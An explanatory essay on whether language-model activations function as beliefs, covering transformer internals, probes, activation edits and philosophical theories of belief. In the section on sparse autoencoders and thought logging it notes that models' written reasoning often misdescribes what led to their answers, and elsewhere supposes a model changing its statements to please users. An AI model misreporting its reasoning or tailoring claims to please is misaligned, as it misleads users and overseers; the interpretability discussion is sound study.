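# Do the internal activations of language models function as beliefs?

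## Activations, representations and beliefs: what the terms mean

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Given the words "The capital of France is", a current model will almost always continue with "Paris". When a person gives that answer, we usually explain it by saying she believes that Paris is the capital of France. The same belief explains other things she does, such as booking a train to Paris when she wants to see the French parliament. Whether anything inside the model also believes this depends partly on what a belief is, which philosophers have long debated, and partly on what happens in the model between the prompt and the answer. Researchers can record every number the model computes, change any of them, and run the sentence again, which they can't do when they study people.

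### From the prompt to the prediction

Nearly all language models today are transformers, a network design from 2017. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe how a transformer processes the prompt "New Orleans is in". A transformer processes the sentence about France in the same way.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word here makes one token, there are five. The model then looks up each token in a table to find its input embedding, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. "France" has the same input embedding in a history of wine as in a football report.

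The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Attention moves information between positions: at each token it computes a weighted mix of what the vectors at that token and at the earlier ones contain, with larger weights for tokens that matter more in the context. Then a small feed-forward network works on each position by itself. Neither step overwrites the vector that was there. Each adds its result to it, so that every position has a running total, which engineers call the residual stream. With some rescaling left out, the equations in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) come to this, where z_i is the running vector at position i:

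z_i ← z_i + attention(z_1, …, z_i)

z_i ← z_i + feedforward(z_i)

An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token position. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents all the activations for a text as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. The paper's test model, Google's Gemma-3-4B-it, is small by present standards, but its 34 layers produce 170 activations for the five tokens about France. Each activation contains 2,560 numbers, for a total of 435,200.

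The model predicts the next token using only the top-row vector above the last token, "is". It multiplies this vector by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary had just three words, with scores of 5 for "Paris", 2 for "Lyon" and −1 for "banana", their probabilities would be about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

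So whatever the model computes about France has to move from the word "France" to the word "is". *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studied prompts of exactly this form and found that feed-forward networks in the early layers build up the vector at the country's position. Attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) at the last token then draw on that position and raise the score of the capital. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that in GPT-2 small, an early and very small model, the name of the country became noticeable in the vector at the last position at layer 9. One layer later, the capital became more probable than the country.

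A language model uses two sets of numbers, weights and activations, which newcomers easily confuse. The weights are the numbers in the embedding table, the attention heads, the feed-forward networks and the final matrix. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are computed anew for each text. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that every new conversation begins with the model in the same state and with no memory of earlier prompts. (Products that appear to remember a user commonly do it by pasting stored notes into the new prompt.) An activation therefore belongs to an instance, meaning a model together with one particular text. Two people talking to the same model at the same time are using the same weights, but their conversations produce different activations.

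An activation also differs from the input embedding it started from. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy". The input embedding of "it" is the same in every English sentence. As the vector passes through the layers, attention can add the information that this "it" refers to the class. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at "France" are the same in "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France was", but different in "The wines of France are". When researchers ask what a model has computed about a word, they mean the activations, since the input embedding is fixed before the model processes any of the text.

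### Reading activations and changing them

Nobody can tell what an activation represents by looking at its 2,560 numbers. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from the activations. To build one for truth, they might run a thousand true and false statements through a model, record the layer 15 activation at the last token of each statement, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe is separate from the model and receives only the activations, not the statements.

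A linear probe is the simplest sort. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of numbers of the same length that the probe has learned, and b is one more learned number. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Take an activation with only two entries, h = (2, 1), and a probe with w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5. Then w·h is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, adding b gives 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73. If the property is truth, the probe puts the chance that this statement is true at 73%.

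The vector w is a direction in the space of possible activations. Moving h along this direction changes the probe's output, while moving it at right angles does not. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with a two-dimensional example in which points for true and false claims separate along an arrow, which in a real model would be called a truth direction. They caution that the arrow may instead track another property that correlates with truth. A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

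To find out what difference an activation makes, researchers edit it during processing and let the layers above recompute. Such an edit is an intervention, and three kinds come up constantly:

- Adding a direction: h becomes h + αv, where v is a vector and α sets how far to push.
- Removing a direction: h becomes h − (v·h)v, where v has length 1. The subtracted part is exactly the amount of v that h contained.
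- Copying: h becomes the activation from the same layer and position in another run, on a different text.

The toy probe shows what the first two do. Scaling w to length 1 gives v, roughly (0.89, −0.45). Adding 2v to h = (2, 1) raises the probe's output from 0.73 to 0.96, and subtracting 2v lowers it to 0.23. Removing h's component along v leaves (0.8, 1.6). The dot product of w with this vector is zero, so the output is the sigmoid of b alone, about 0.38, as it would be for any starting h.

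Zahedi and colleagues tested all of this on capitals. Each quiz-style prompt gave five worked examples and ended with a new country, whose capital the model had to name. At the last token, they added a direction taken from another capital's row in the model's output matrix. When they did this at layer 7 or above, that capital became the top prediction in at least 90% of cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an edit at the last token can make the model output a word without changing anything that connects countries with capitals.

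The edits at the country's own position were more informative. The researchers removed the direction for one country, say France, and added twice as much of the direction for another, say Japan. They took these directions from a published estimate of how, on average, small changes at a given layer of this model affect its output. At the best layer, the model then gave the other country's capital for 73 of 100 pairs, while random edits of the same size never worked. Copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other country succeeded 99% of the time at its best layer, but copying works only up to a certain layer. In a prompt about Russia, copying in the activation for Japan produced "Tokyo" at any layer up to 21. From layer 22, the model still answered "Moscow", because it had already passed the information needed for the answer from the country's position to later tokens.

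Adding a direction is also called steering, and it can change how a model describes itself. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a direction that became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. When they held the direction at ten times its normal maximum strength and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

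### Carrier and content

Every edit above acts on numbers. Saying that those numbers stand for France, or for a bridge, is a further claim. Philosophers such as Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, distinguish the vehicle (or carrier) of a representation, a physical state with causes and effects, from its content, which is what the state means.

Her example is a machine that adds. Described physically, it goes into one state, then another, and the two together cause it to go into a third. The machine computes addition if we can pair each state with a number so that the third state's number is always the sum of the first two. The states are the carriers and the numbers are their contents. In the language model, the carrier might be the activation at "France" after layer 12, and its content, if it has one, might be the country. The same content can have different carriers. For example,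 the activation at "France" in another model may be a longer list of entirely different numbers.

Egan also explains that a pairing is not enough for representation, because with some ingenuity one can pair the states of almost anything with numbers. On what she calls the received view, which she goes on to criticise, a state that represents must also be able to misrepresent. Beliefs meet this condition because they can be mistaken. A tree's rings correspond to its age, but when a drought leaves a ring out, the tree has not made a mistake about its age. Suppose a model answers "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France, and researchers trace the answer to the activation at "France". If that activation represents the country's capital, it does so falsely, but if it is only a link in the chain of causes that produced the answer, there is nothing false about it.

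Engineers and philosophers most often misunderstand each other over the word "representation". Millière and Buckner note that machine-learning practitioners call almost any activation pattern a representation if it correlates with some feature of the input, or merely mediates between layers. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, objects to this usage and reserves the word for things that stand for other things. In the strict sense, a representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and affects the system's processing because of what it stands for. Transformers clearly have activations, but whether any of them are representations in this sense is open to argument. Theories of what gives a state its content imply different answers.

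### Belief and its neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude people have when they take something to be the case. What they take to be the case is a proposition, a claim that can be true or false. Sentences in different languages can express the same proposition, so someone who believes what "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" both express has one belief, not two. That Paris is the capital of France is a proposition, but Paris and France themselves are not, so even a genuine representation of France would not yet be a belief.

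Chalmers observes that the concepts of killing and of humans are both active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Similarly, "Paris" and "France" might both be readable in a language model's activations after it processes the sentence "Paris is not the capital of France". Finding the two names there would not show which claim, if any, the model represents.

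Identifying the proposition that a state represents also doesn't settle which attitude the state is. People can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, or suppose for the sake of argument that it will, and the proposition is the same in each case. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) give the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. If the fridge is empty, her belief was wrong, but her desire is merely unsatisfied. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Supposition differs from both, since a novelist can suppose that Lyon is the capital of France without making a mistake.

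According to functionalism, a widely held view, an attitude is a belief because of the role it plays. In Mandelbaum and Ballarini's account, beliefs typically arise from evidence, serve as premises in reasoning, and lead people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the beliefs were true. A language model outputs text, or commands that other software carries out, so the action part of this role must be adapted somewhat before anyone can look for it in a network.

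Belief, or something close to it, also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). One traditional way to measure credence is through bets. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. Lotteries pose a problem for the view that full belief is just high credence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone with one lottery ticket may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still treat the matter as open, yet fully believe that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower. Philosophers still dispute how full belief and credence are related.

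A language model's output probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next, not how likely a claim is to be true. In a list of common geography mistakes, for example, "The capital of Australia is" should very probably continue with "Sydney", so a model that predicts "Sydney" has predicted well even though the claim is false. Millière and Buckner report an argument by the philosophers Keeling and Street that deriving a credence in a claim from such probabilities is an intractable problem. That may be too strong for simple questions asked plainly, but even then the output probability should not be treated as a credence in itself.

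The last distinction is between standing and occurrent beliefs. A standing, or dispositional, belief is one a person holds even when not thinking about it. For example, most people believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they are asleep. The belief is occurrent when they call it to mind to answer a question. Chalmers applies this distinction to neural networks, where occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and standing ones in the weights. If he is right, a search through activations can find only occurrent beliefs, and a belief about France that no text has called up would have to be in the weights. His division is rough and fits less well for information a model gets from the prompt. When a text opens by stating that Anna has moved to Lyon, the weights hold no record of it. The activations at those early tokens store the information for as long as the text lasts,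 whether or not anything later uses it.

Not every standing belief needs to be stored separately. Most people believe that the solar system has fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and it would be odd if the brain stored each of these beliefs separately. A common explanation is that people store the belief that there are eight and can quickly derive the rest. If so, failing to find a particular claim stored in a network would not show that the network lacks the belief.

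Philosophers who agree on these terms can still disagree about whether the model that answers "Paris" has a belief. Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal representation of it that functions as a belief, so for them the question depends on the model's activations and weights. Others hold that belief is a pattern in behaviour. Interpretationists say that a system has whatever beliefs best explain and predict its behaviour as rational, while dispositionalists say that believing something means being disposed to act, speak and react as a believer would. A third group holds that language models have no beliefs.

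## The representationalist case for beliefs inside a language model

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor was the best-known defender of representationalism. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he set out the view that a person who believes that Paris is in France has an internal state that means that Paris is in France and does the job of a belief. If a state with the same meaning did the job of a desire, the person would want Paris to be in France. Philosophers often picture these two jobs as a belief box and a desire box, with the same sentence able to go into either, but the boxes don't stand for places in the brain.

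Fodor argued for this view because it could explain, among other things, how thoughts cause sensible action. A woman who wants to see the Louvre and believes it is in Paris buys a ticket to Paris. Her belief and desire cause the purchase, and the purchase also makes sense given what they mean. This is puzzling because brain cells react to chemistry, not to meaning. Fodor based his answer on computers. A programmer can write a rule that takes any two sentences joined by "and" and prints the first. Given "Paris is in France and Lyon is in France", the computer prints "Paris is in France". The rule uses only the shapes of the symbols, yet it never leads from a truth to a falsehood. If beliefs have parts arranged like the words of a sentence, a brain could reason by such rules.

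The view also explains why anyone who can think one thought can think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that Anna loves Ben can think that Ben loves Anna. Fodor called this systematicity. A tourist with a phrasebook may know how to say only one of these in English, but anyone who understands English understands both. If a thought consists of reusable parts, whoever has the parts for one of these thoughts has them for the other, and can also combine them into thoughts that nobody has had before.

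### Symbols or vectors

In 1988, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue against neural networks as models of thought. Networks at the time were small and had no obvious sentence-like parts. They argued that if a network contains structured symbols, it is just one way of building a symbol-processing machine and explains nothing new about thought. If it contains none, on their view, it might learn to represent that Anna loves Ben without being able to represent that Ben loves Anna, whereas people who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other.

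Paul Smolensky, another cognitive scientist, replied that vectors can have structure without containing symbols. In his scheme, a claim has roles, such as the thing located and the place where it is, and each role has a filler. Let the fillers be Paris = (1, 2) and France = (3, 1). Simply adding them gives (4, 3) for "Paris is in France" and also for "France is in Paris", so the sum loses the difference between a truth and a falsehood. Smolensky's remedy is to give each role a vector too, say (1, 1) for the thing located and (1, −1) for the place, and to multiply every number in a filler by every number in its role before adding:

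- Paris as the thing located: (1, 1, 2, 2)
- France as the place: (3, −3, 1, −1)
- "Paris is in France", the sum of these: (4, −2, 3, 1)

The same steps turn "France is in Paris" into (4, 2, 3, −1), so the two claims now have different vectors. We can also recover the parts of a claim from its vector. To find which thing is being located in "Paris is in France", we split the claim's vector into the pairs (4, −2) and (3, 1), take the dot product of each pair with (1, 1), and halve the results. This gives (1, 2), which is Paris. Using (1, −1) in the same way gives (3, 1), which is France. A single layer of a neural network can do this arithmetic.

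Fodor made an objection to Smolensky's vector in a 1990 paper with Brian McLaughlin that looks weaker now than it did then. When someone writes "Paris is in France", the word "Paris" is on the page and can have effects, but none of the four numbers in (4, −2, 3, 1) stands for Paris. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that the parts of Smolensky's vector are not really there, so they can't cause anything. In the experiments on capitals by Zahedi and colleagues, no single number in an activation stood for France either, but replacing the direction for France with the one for Japan usually changed the answer to "Tokyo", so a component of a vector can evidently have effects of its own.

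Fodor and McLaughlin's other objection has held up better. They said Smolensky had shown that a network can be systematic, but not that it has to be. We therefore have to test whether a given network is systematic, and language models have failed some tests. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse". Berglund and colleagues had reported that models that could handle "A is B" failed with "B is A".

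A representationalist doesn't have to accept Fodor's language of thought. Chalmers argues that a system can have attitudes to propositions without one, and that this may be true of humans. He also allows for contents that are not like sentences. A mouse's internal map can represent where things are correctly or incorrectly, although no part of it resembles a subject or a verb. Representationalism requires only a state that has a truth value and functions as a belief.

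### From concepts to claims

Chalmers calls the search for such states in AI systems propositional interpretability, and contrasts it with conceptual interpretability, which looks for concepts such as Paris or France. As the example of "Paris is not the capital of France" showed, finding both concepts in a model is not enough to find the claim that Paris is in France. A list of active concepts also doesn't show which ones belong together. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France, the list contains the same four concepts as it would if they had swapped countries.

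To recover the claim, a researcher has to find out which concepts belong together. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024) that does this for simple texts. One probe picks out names from a model's activations and another picks out countries. A "binding probe" then matches each name with a country to produce a proposition such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The match is possible because the activations for concepts that belong together share values in one small part of activation space. This mechanism differs from Smolensky's multiplication, but it also keeps track of who lives where without sentence-like symbols.

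A system's attitude toward what it represents also matters. Chalmers points out that if an AI system that handles loan applications represents that members of a certain group are often turned down, this could be a belief or a goal.

Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a second system would use the computational facts about an AI system to list its attitudes as they change. In his small example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, then a judgment, held with credence 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A full log would be impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every other claim q. He therefore suggests logging only active judgments, or only the most important attitudes. A richer log would also give the system's reasons by linking each attitude to the earlier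 ones that produced it.

Existing tools do part of this. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Chalmers reports that the largest autoencoder in that study had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time. Slightly under half of the features seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. A sparse autoencoder could log concepts without anyone deciding in advance what to look for, but few of its features seem to represent whole claims. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer do express whole claims, but the written reasoning often misdescribes or leaves out what led to the answer.

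Activation oracles, a newer method, come closer to the log of beliefs that Chalmers wanted. They are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the method partly answers the worry that probes find information the model never uses. That seems too generous, because an oracle is in effect a very large and flexible probe, and it may report information that can be decoded from the activations but doesn't affect the output. A log of beliefs would also need evidence that each entry functions as a belief.

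### Representations and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether chatbots such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions. They examine both whether the model has internal representations of the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act, because they think nearly every theory of belief explains belief by some combination of the two.

Goldstein and Levinstein are fairly confident that language models have internal representations. Because philosophers disagree about what makes a state a representation, the two collect conditions from several rival theories and argue that language models meet them all. A representation should carry information about the world, affect behaviour, and take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Its structure should mirror what it represents, and it should have come about through some process of selection.

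Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data contained no rules and no picture of the board. Probes trained on the network's activations nonetheless classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The activations therefore carried the information, but the network might have kept only a record of the moves, from which the probes had learned to work out the board. So the researchers edited the activations to change the state of a square, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

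As evidence of reasoning, representationalists cite a network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the network first memorised its training examples and later switched to a general method, which places the numbers on a circle and adds them there. It could then solve problems it had not seen.

The evidence on structure is more mixed. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few examples that paired the names of reddish colours with their numerical codes, and found that it could then match names and codes for blues. This suggests that the model had some grasp of how colours relate to one another, but the test measured answers, not activations. A study by Abdou and colleagues (2021) is more directly relevant because it examined the vectors for colour words in models trained only on text. The arrangement of these vectors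 partly matched people's judgements of how similar colours are.

Training selects weights that predict text well, much as evolution selects traits that help animals survive. The 2024 version of Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that both processes give a system's parts a function that they can perform well or badly, so it doesn't matter that mutations are random and training adjustments are not.

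Much of the best evidence comes from small networks trained on a single task, unlike ChatGPT. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that even Othello-GPT relies partly on rules of thumb alongside its model of the board. Their 2026 version adds results from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When it writes rhyming verse, features for possible rhyme words become active before it writes the line that leads up to them, and it answers some factual questions by combining separately stored facts. These results make it harder to dismiss the evidence from small networks as irrelevant.

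Goldstein and Levinstein reach no verdict on whether language models have dispositions to act. The strongest new evidence that they do comes from coding agents, which are language models with access to files and software tools. A coding agent can break a task into steps, write code across several files, run tests and change its plan when they fail. It is natural to explain this behaviour by the agent's goals and its beliefs about the code. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the user supplies the goals, that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and that training, system prompts and user instructions pull the agent's behaviour in different directions. The point about goals seems the weakest, at least as an objection to belief, since an employee's tasks usually come from someone else too, and she still has genuine beliefs about her work.

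Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to their case. A slight change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently. If an internal state guides behaviour under one wording but not another, it is doubtful that the state functions as a belief. They sketch two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, in which case differences between conversations are no more surprising than differences between people. Or the model may have a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and change what it says without changing what it believes.

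The second reply would be hard to test from a model's answers alone, because any inconsistency could pass for a lie. A representationalist can also check whether the internal state that represents the claim stays the same while the answers vary, as it should if the reply is right. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle for representationalists than for interpretationists, who rely on behaviour, partly because researchers can inspect a model's internal states completely.

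### Four standards for a belief-like state

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether a model, to have beliefs, must not only represent claims but also mark them as true or false and use the marks in deciding what to output. Herrmann and Levinstein build their account around this idea. They propose looking for the marks inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief from outside don't work. An economist can measure people's confidence by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may have no interest in it.

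"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" sets four standards that an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. It illustrates all four with a two-dimensional example in which each sentence is a dot, and dots further along an arrow are sentences the model marks more strongly as true.

**Accuracy.** On questions where the model ought to know the answer, most of the dots for true sentences should lie further along the arrow than the dots for false ones. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why language models perform so well, and true beliefs explain success in a way that false ones don't. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on nothing but lies could have beliefs that are reasonable but false. They decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. The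 questions have to be basic ones, just as people trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language start with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy.

Accuracy alone does not show that a direction in a model's activations tracks truth, because researchers can only measure accuracy on settled facts. A direction that tracked what is easy to verify online, or what most Westerners accept, would score just as well on those facts.

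To represent beliefs, a direction in the model's activation space should be coherent. Sentences with the same meaning, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", should lie at about the same point along it, and a sentence and its negation should lie far apart. If the direction works for two sentences separately, it should also work for the sentence that joins them with "and". Coherence matters partly because standard accounts of rational belief require consistency, and partly because nobody could tell what the model believed if rewording a question changed the measurement.

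Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent believer should be sure that the number is either even or odd. But coherence is easy to achieve without tracking the truth, since the claims that are true in a consistent work of fiction also fit together.

Uniformity means that the same direction in a model's activation space should separate true sentences from false ones on every subject. Suppose that the activations for true sentences about cities lie to the right of those for false ones, while the activations for true sentences about plants lie above those for false ones. A probe trained on cities would measure only how far to the right an activation lies, so it couldn't separate true from false sentences about plants. If one direction worked for every subject, researchers could train a probe on subjects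 where they know the answers and apply it where they don't.

Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because its purpose is to make the representation useful to people who study the model. Whether a representation counts as uniform depends partly on the tools those people have. If a model represented the truth of complicated sentences in later layers than the truth of simple ones, a probe at one layer would not detect both. A method that could predict the right layer for each sentence would detect both, and the representation would count as uniform even though nothing inside the model had changed.

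A representationalist in Fodor's tradition could reasonably object that whether a state is a belief should not depend on how easily anyone can find it. Herrmann and Levinstein partly agree. They grant that a model that tracks truth differently in different domains would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation. There is also an argument for uniformity across domains that doesn't depend on ease of detection. Someone deciding whether to take a plant to Paris has to combine what she believes about plants with what she believes about Paris. If a model does the same, at some point in its processing it must represent the truth or falsity of both claims in a form that the same machinery can use.

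The model should use the mark, together with other information, to determine its output, because standard accounts take beliefs to guide action. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the model is advising someone who is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. A researcher then moves the dot for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the arrow. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the mark.

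Real cases are harder to judge because the effect of a belief depends on the rest of the system, including its goals. Someone who wants to deceive you needs true beliefs as much as someone who wants to help you, but will say different things. Without knowing roughly what a model is trying to do, a researcher can't always predict how changing one of its beliefs should change its answers. Harding's criteria for linguistic representations also require that the model use the representation, but use is easier to test in grammar because changing a subject from plural to singular should change the verb from "are" to "is".

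Herrmann and Levinstein do not claim that any current model meets all four standards, and they think that if none does, talking about model beliefs will not help much. But a state that fails one standard might still play part of the role of a belief, which is a reason to distinguish what a state represents from how the model uses it.

### The ladder from embedding to belief

The requirements so far form a ladder. Each rung adds something that the one below it lacks:

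| Rung | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | The fixed vector for "Paris" | Any information about the text at hand |
| Concept | An activation that stands for the city of Paris | A truth value |
| Claim | Activations that together represent that Paris is in France | An attitude, since the model might only be supposing it |
| Claim taken as true and acted on | The same activations, marked as true and used to draw conclusions and choose an answer | Possibly breadth |

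An input embedding is fixed, so it has no truth value. The one for "Paris" is the same in "Paris is in France", "Paris is not in France" and "Is Paris in France?" The table of embeddings as a whole resembles a map, which can be wrong about how things are related. Goldstein and Levinstein note, for example, that the difference between the vectors for "Paris" and "France" is similar to the difference between those for "Tokyo" and "Japan". A single vector is more like one dot from the map, which shows no relations by itself.

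A state can affect a model's output while representing only a concept, not a claim. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped the direction for France with the one for Japan, the model's answer changed as it should have, but the edited activation may have represented only a country and not a claim about it. A state can also represent a claim without functioning as a belief. If a binding probe recovers the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, this doesn't show that the model treats it as true, since the text might have been a joke or a lie.

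A proto-belief is an internal state that meets some but not all of the conditions for belief. It must be on the claim rung or higher, because states below that rung are only ingredients of beliefs and can't be true or false. Othello-GPT's representation of a square is a good example, and within the game it is on the top rung. As Chalmers describes it, the content is a whole claim, such as that there is a black tile on e4, and editing the representation changes the network's moves appropriately.

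Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. He calls such states generalized propositional attitudes, so that researchers can study them without first settling whether the system has a mind. The thermostat relies on its reading when it turns on the heating, but few people would say that it believes the room is cold. Fodor's original argument suggests that this is because the thermostat can't combine its reading with other information, for example to conclude that the pipes may freeze. Othello-GPT's states are less isolated, since its predictions depend on many squares at once, but these states have no bearing on anything outside the game. A full belief can serve as a premise alongside almost anything else its owner believes. Coherence and uniformity roughly measure how widely a state can be used in this way.

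### Standing beliefs and the weights

Every state on the ladder above the input embedding consists of activations. Goldstein and Levinstein agree with Chalmers that any standing representations would be in the weights. This is a difficulty for a follower of Fodor, because a symbol machine can store each belief as a separate sentence, but a neural network stores many facts in the same weights. Around 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon discussed a small network trained to judge claims such as "Dogs have fur". They argued that no separate part of the network stored any one claim, so nothing in it could be the belief that dogs have fur. Researchers have since learned to edit single facts in a language model's weights, with mixed results, which suggests that some facts are stored more locally.

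A representationalist could reply that the weights need not contain beliefs, and might only enable the model to produce the right activation when a text requires it. But then having a standing belief is just being disposed to form an occurrent one, which concedes a lot to dispositionalism.

The weights of a deployed model also don't change in response to evidence. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it given strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do revise within a conversation, because new information in the prompt changes the activations and the answers. On their reading, Helton's argument allows a model to have occurrent beliefs but no standing ones. The weights would contain fixed representations that guide the model's inferences but aren't beliefs.

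It may be too strict to require that evidence can permanently change a belief. Some people with brain damage can't form lasting new memories. A man with this condition may accept that his office has moved when someone tells him, then set off for the old address an hour later. We would still say he believes the office is at the old address, although no evidence will change this belief for long. A language model whose weights store "Moscow" as the answer and whose prompt gives a different one is in a similar position, except that it returns to the old answer as soon as the next conversation begins.

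## The case for finding beliefs in behaviour

If a man sets off for his old office, we can infer that he believes it is still there from which way he walks, what he tells the taxi driver and how puzzled he looks at the locked door. We don't need to scan his brain. Representationalists treat this behaviour as evidence of a state inside him. Interpretationists and dispositionalists think the belief is the pattern of behaviour itself, and that once we know everything the man does and would do, there is no further fact about what he believes.

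### Interpreters and dispositions

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter living among people whose language she doesn't know. She can't tell what a man means by his words without knowing what he believes, and vice versa. She therefore assumes that he is mostly right and consistent, and adjusts her account of his beliefs, desires and meanings together until what he says and does makes sense. Davidson held that a well-informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about the man's beliefs in this way. David Lewis set a similar puzzle, in which someone knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes and wants. But Lewis only partly supports the case for finding beliefs in behaviour, because he also held that beliefs are inner states with typical causes and effects.

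Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but both would take far too long. It is quicker to assume that the computer wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

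Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied the idea to language models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes their definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires predicts its actions sufficiently well. The word "sufficiently" allows for believers who are often irrational, as people are, but it also makes the standard vague.

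Dispositionalists define belief by what someone tends to do, without appealing to an interpreter. For Ruth Barcan Marcus, to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true, given one's desires and circumstances. *AI Wellbeing* applies such views to an agent from a simulation by Park and colleagues. The agent was a language model with some added software, and its initial goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party. If it behaves across many situations as if it wants a party and has beliefs about who is coming, then it has those beliefs on Marcus's account.

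Eric Schwitzgebel's version covers inferences and feelings as well as actions. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France will say so when asked, will conclude that foreign embassies are probably there, and will feel surprised by a map that marks Lyon as the capital. Schwitzgebel says that people who match such a profile only partly are somewhere between believing and not believing. For language models he has proposed a weaker notion, belief*, which leaves out feelings. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes its behavioural part, which requires that the model consistently output the claim, or text that agrees with it, when asked about it directly.

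None of these views requires any particular pattern of activations. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that, according to interpretationism, a system can have beliefs because of patterns in its behaviour as a whole, whether or not any one part of it corresponds to each belief. They add that the system needn't be conscious or intelligent. Two models with different activations would share a belief if they behaved alike in the relevant ways, just as an alien without neurons could believe that it is raining. Activations still cause the behaviour, so they can help an interpreter predict it. But even if every probe for a certain claim failed, an interpretationist could still say that the model believes the claim.

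Lederman and Mahowald's evidence comes from names. When a photocopier copies a page about Shakespeare, the name on the copy refers to Shakespeare because whoever wrote the page used it to refer to him. Much of what a language model writes could get its meaning from the training data in a similar way. But a model can also make up a name for a new thing, and no text in its training data used that name for that thing. If the model has beliefs and intentions, it is easy to explain why the name refers to the thing, since the model introduced the name to talk about it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that this gives interpretationists evidence that models have beliefs, though they don't argue that interpretationism is true.

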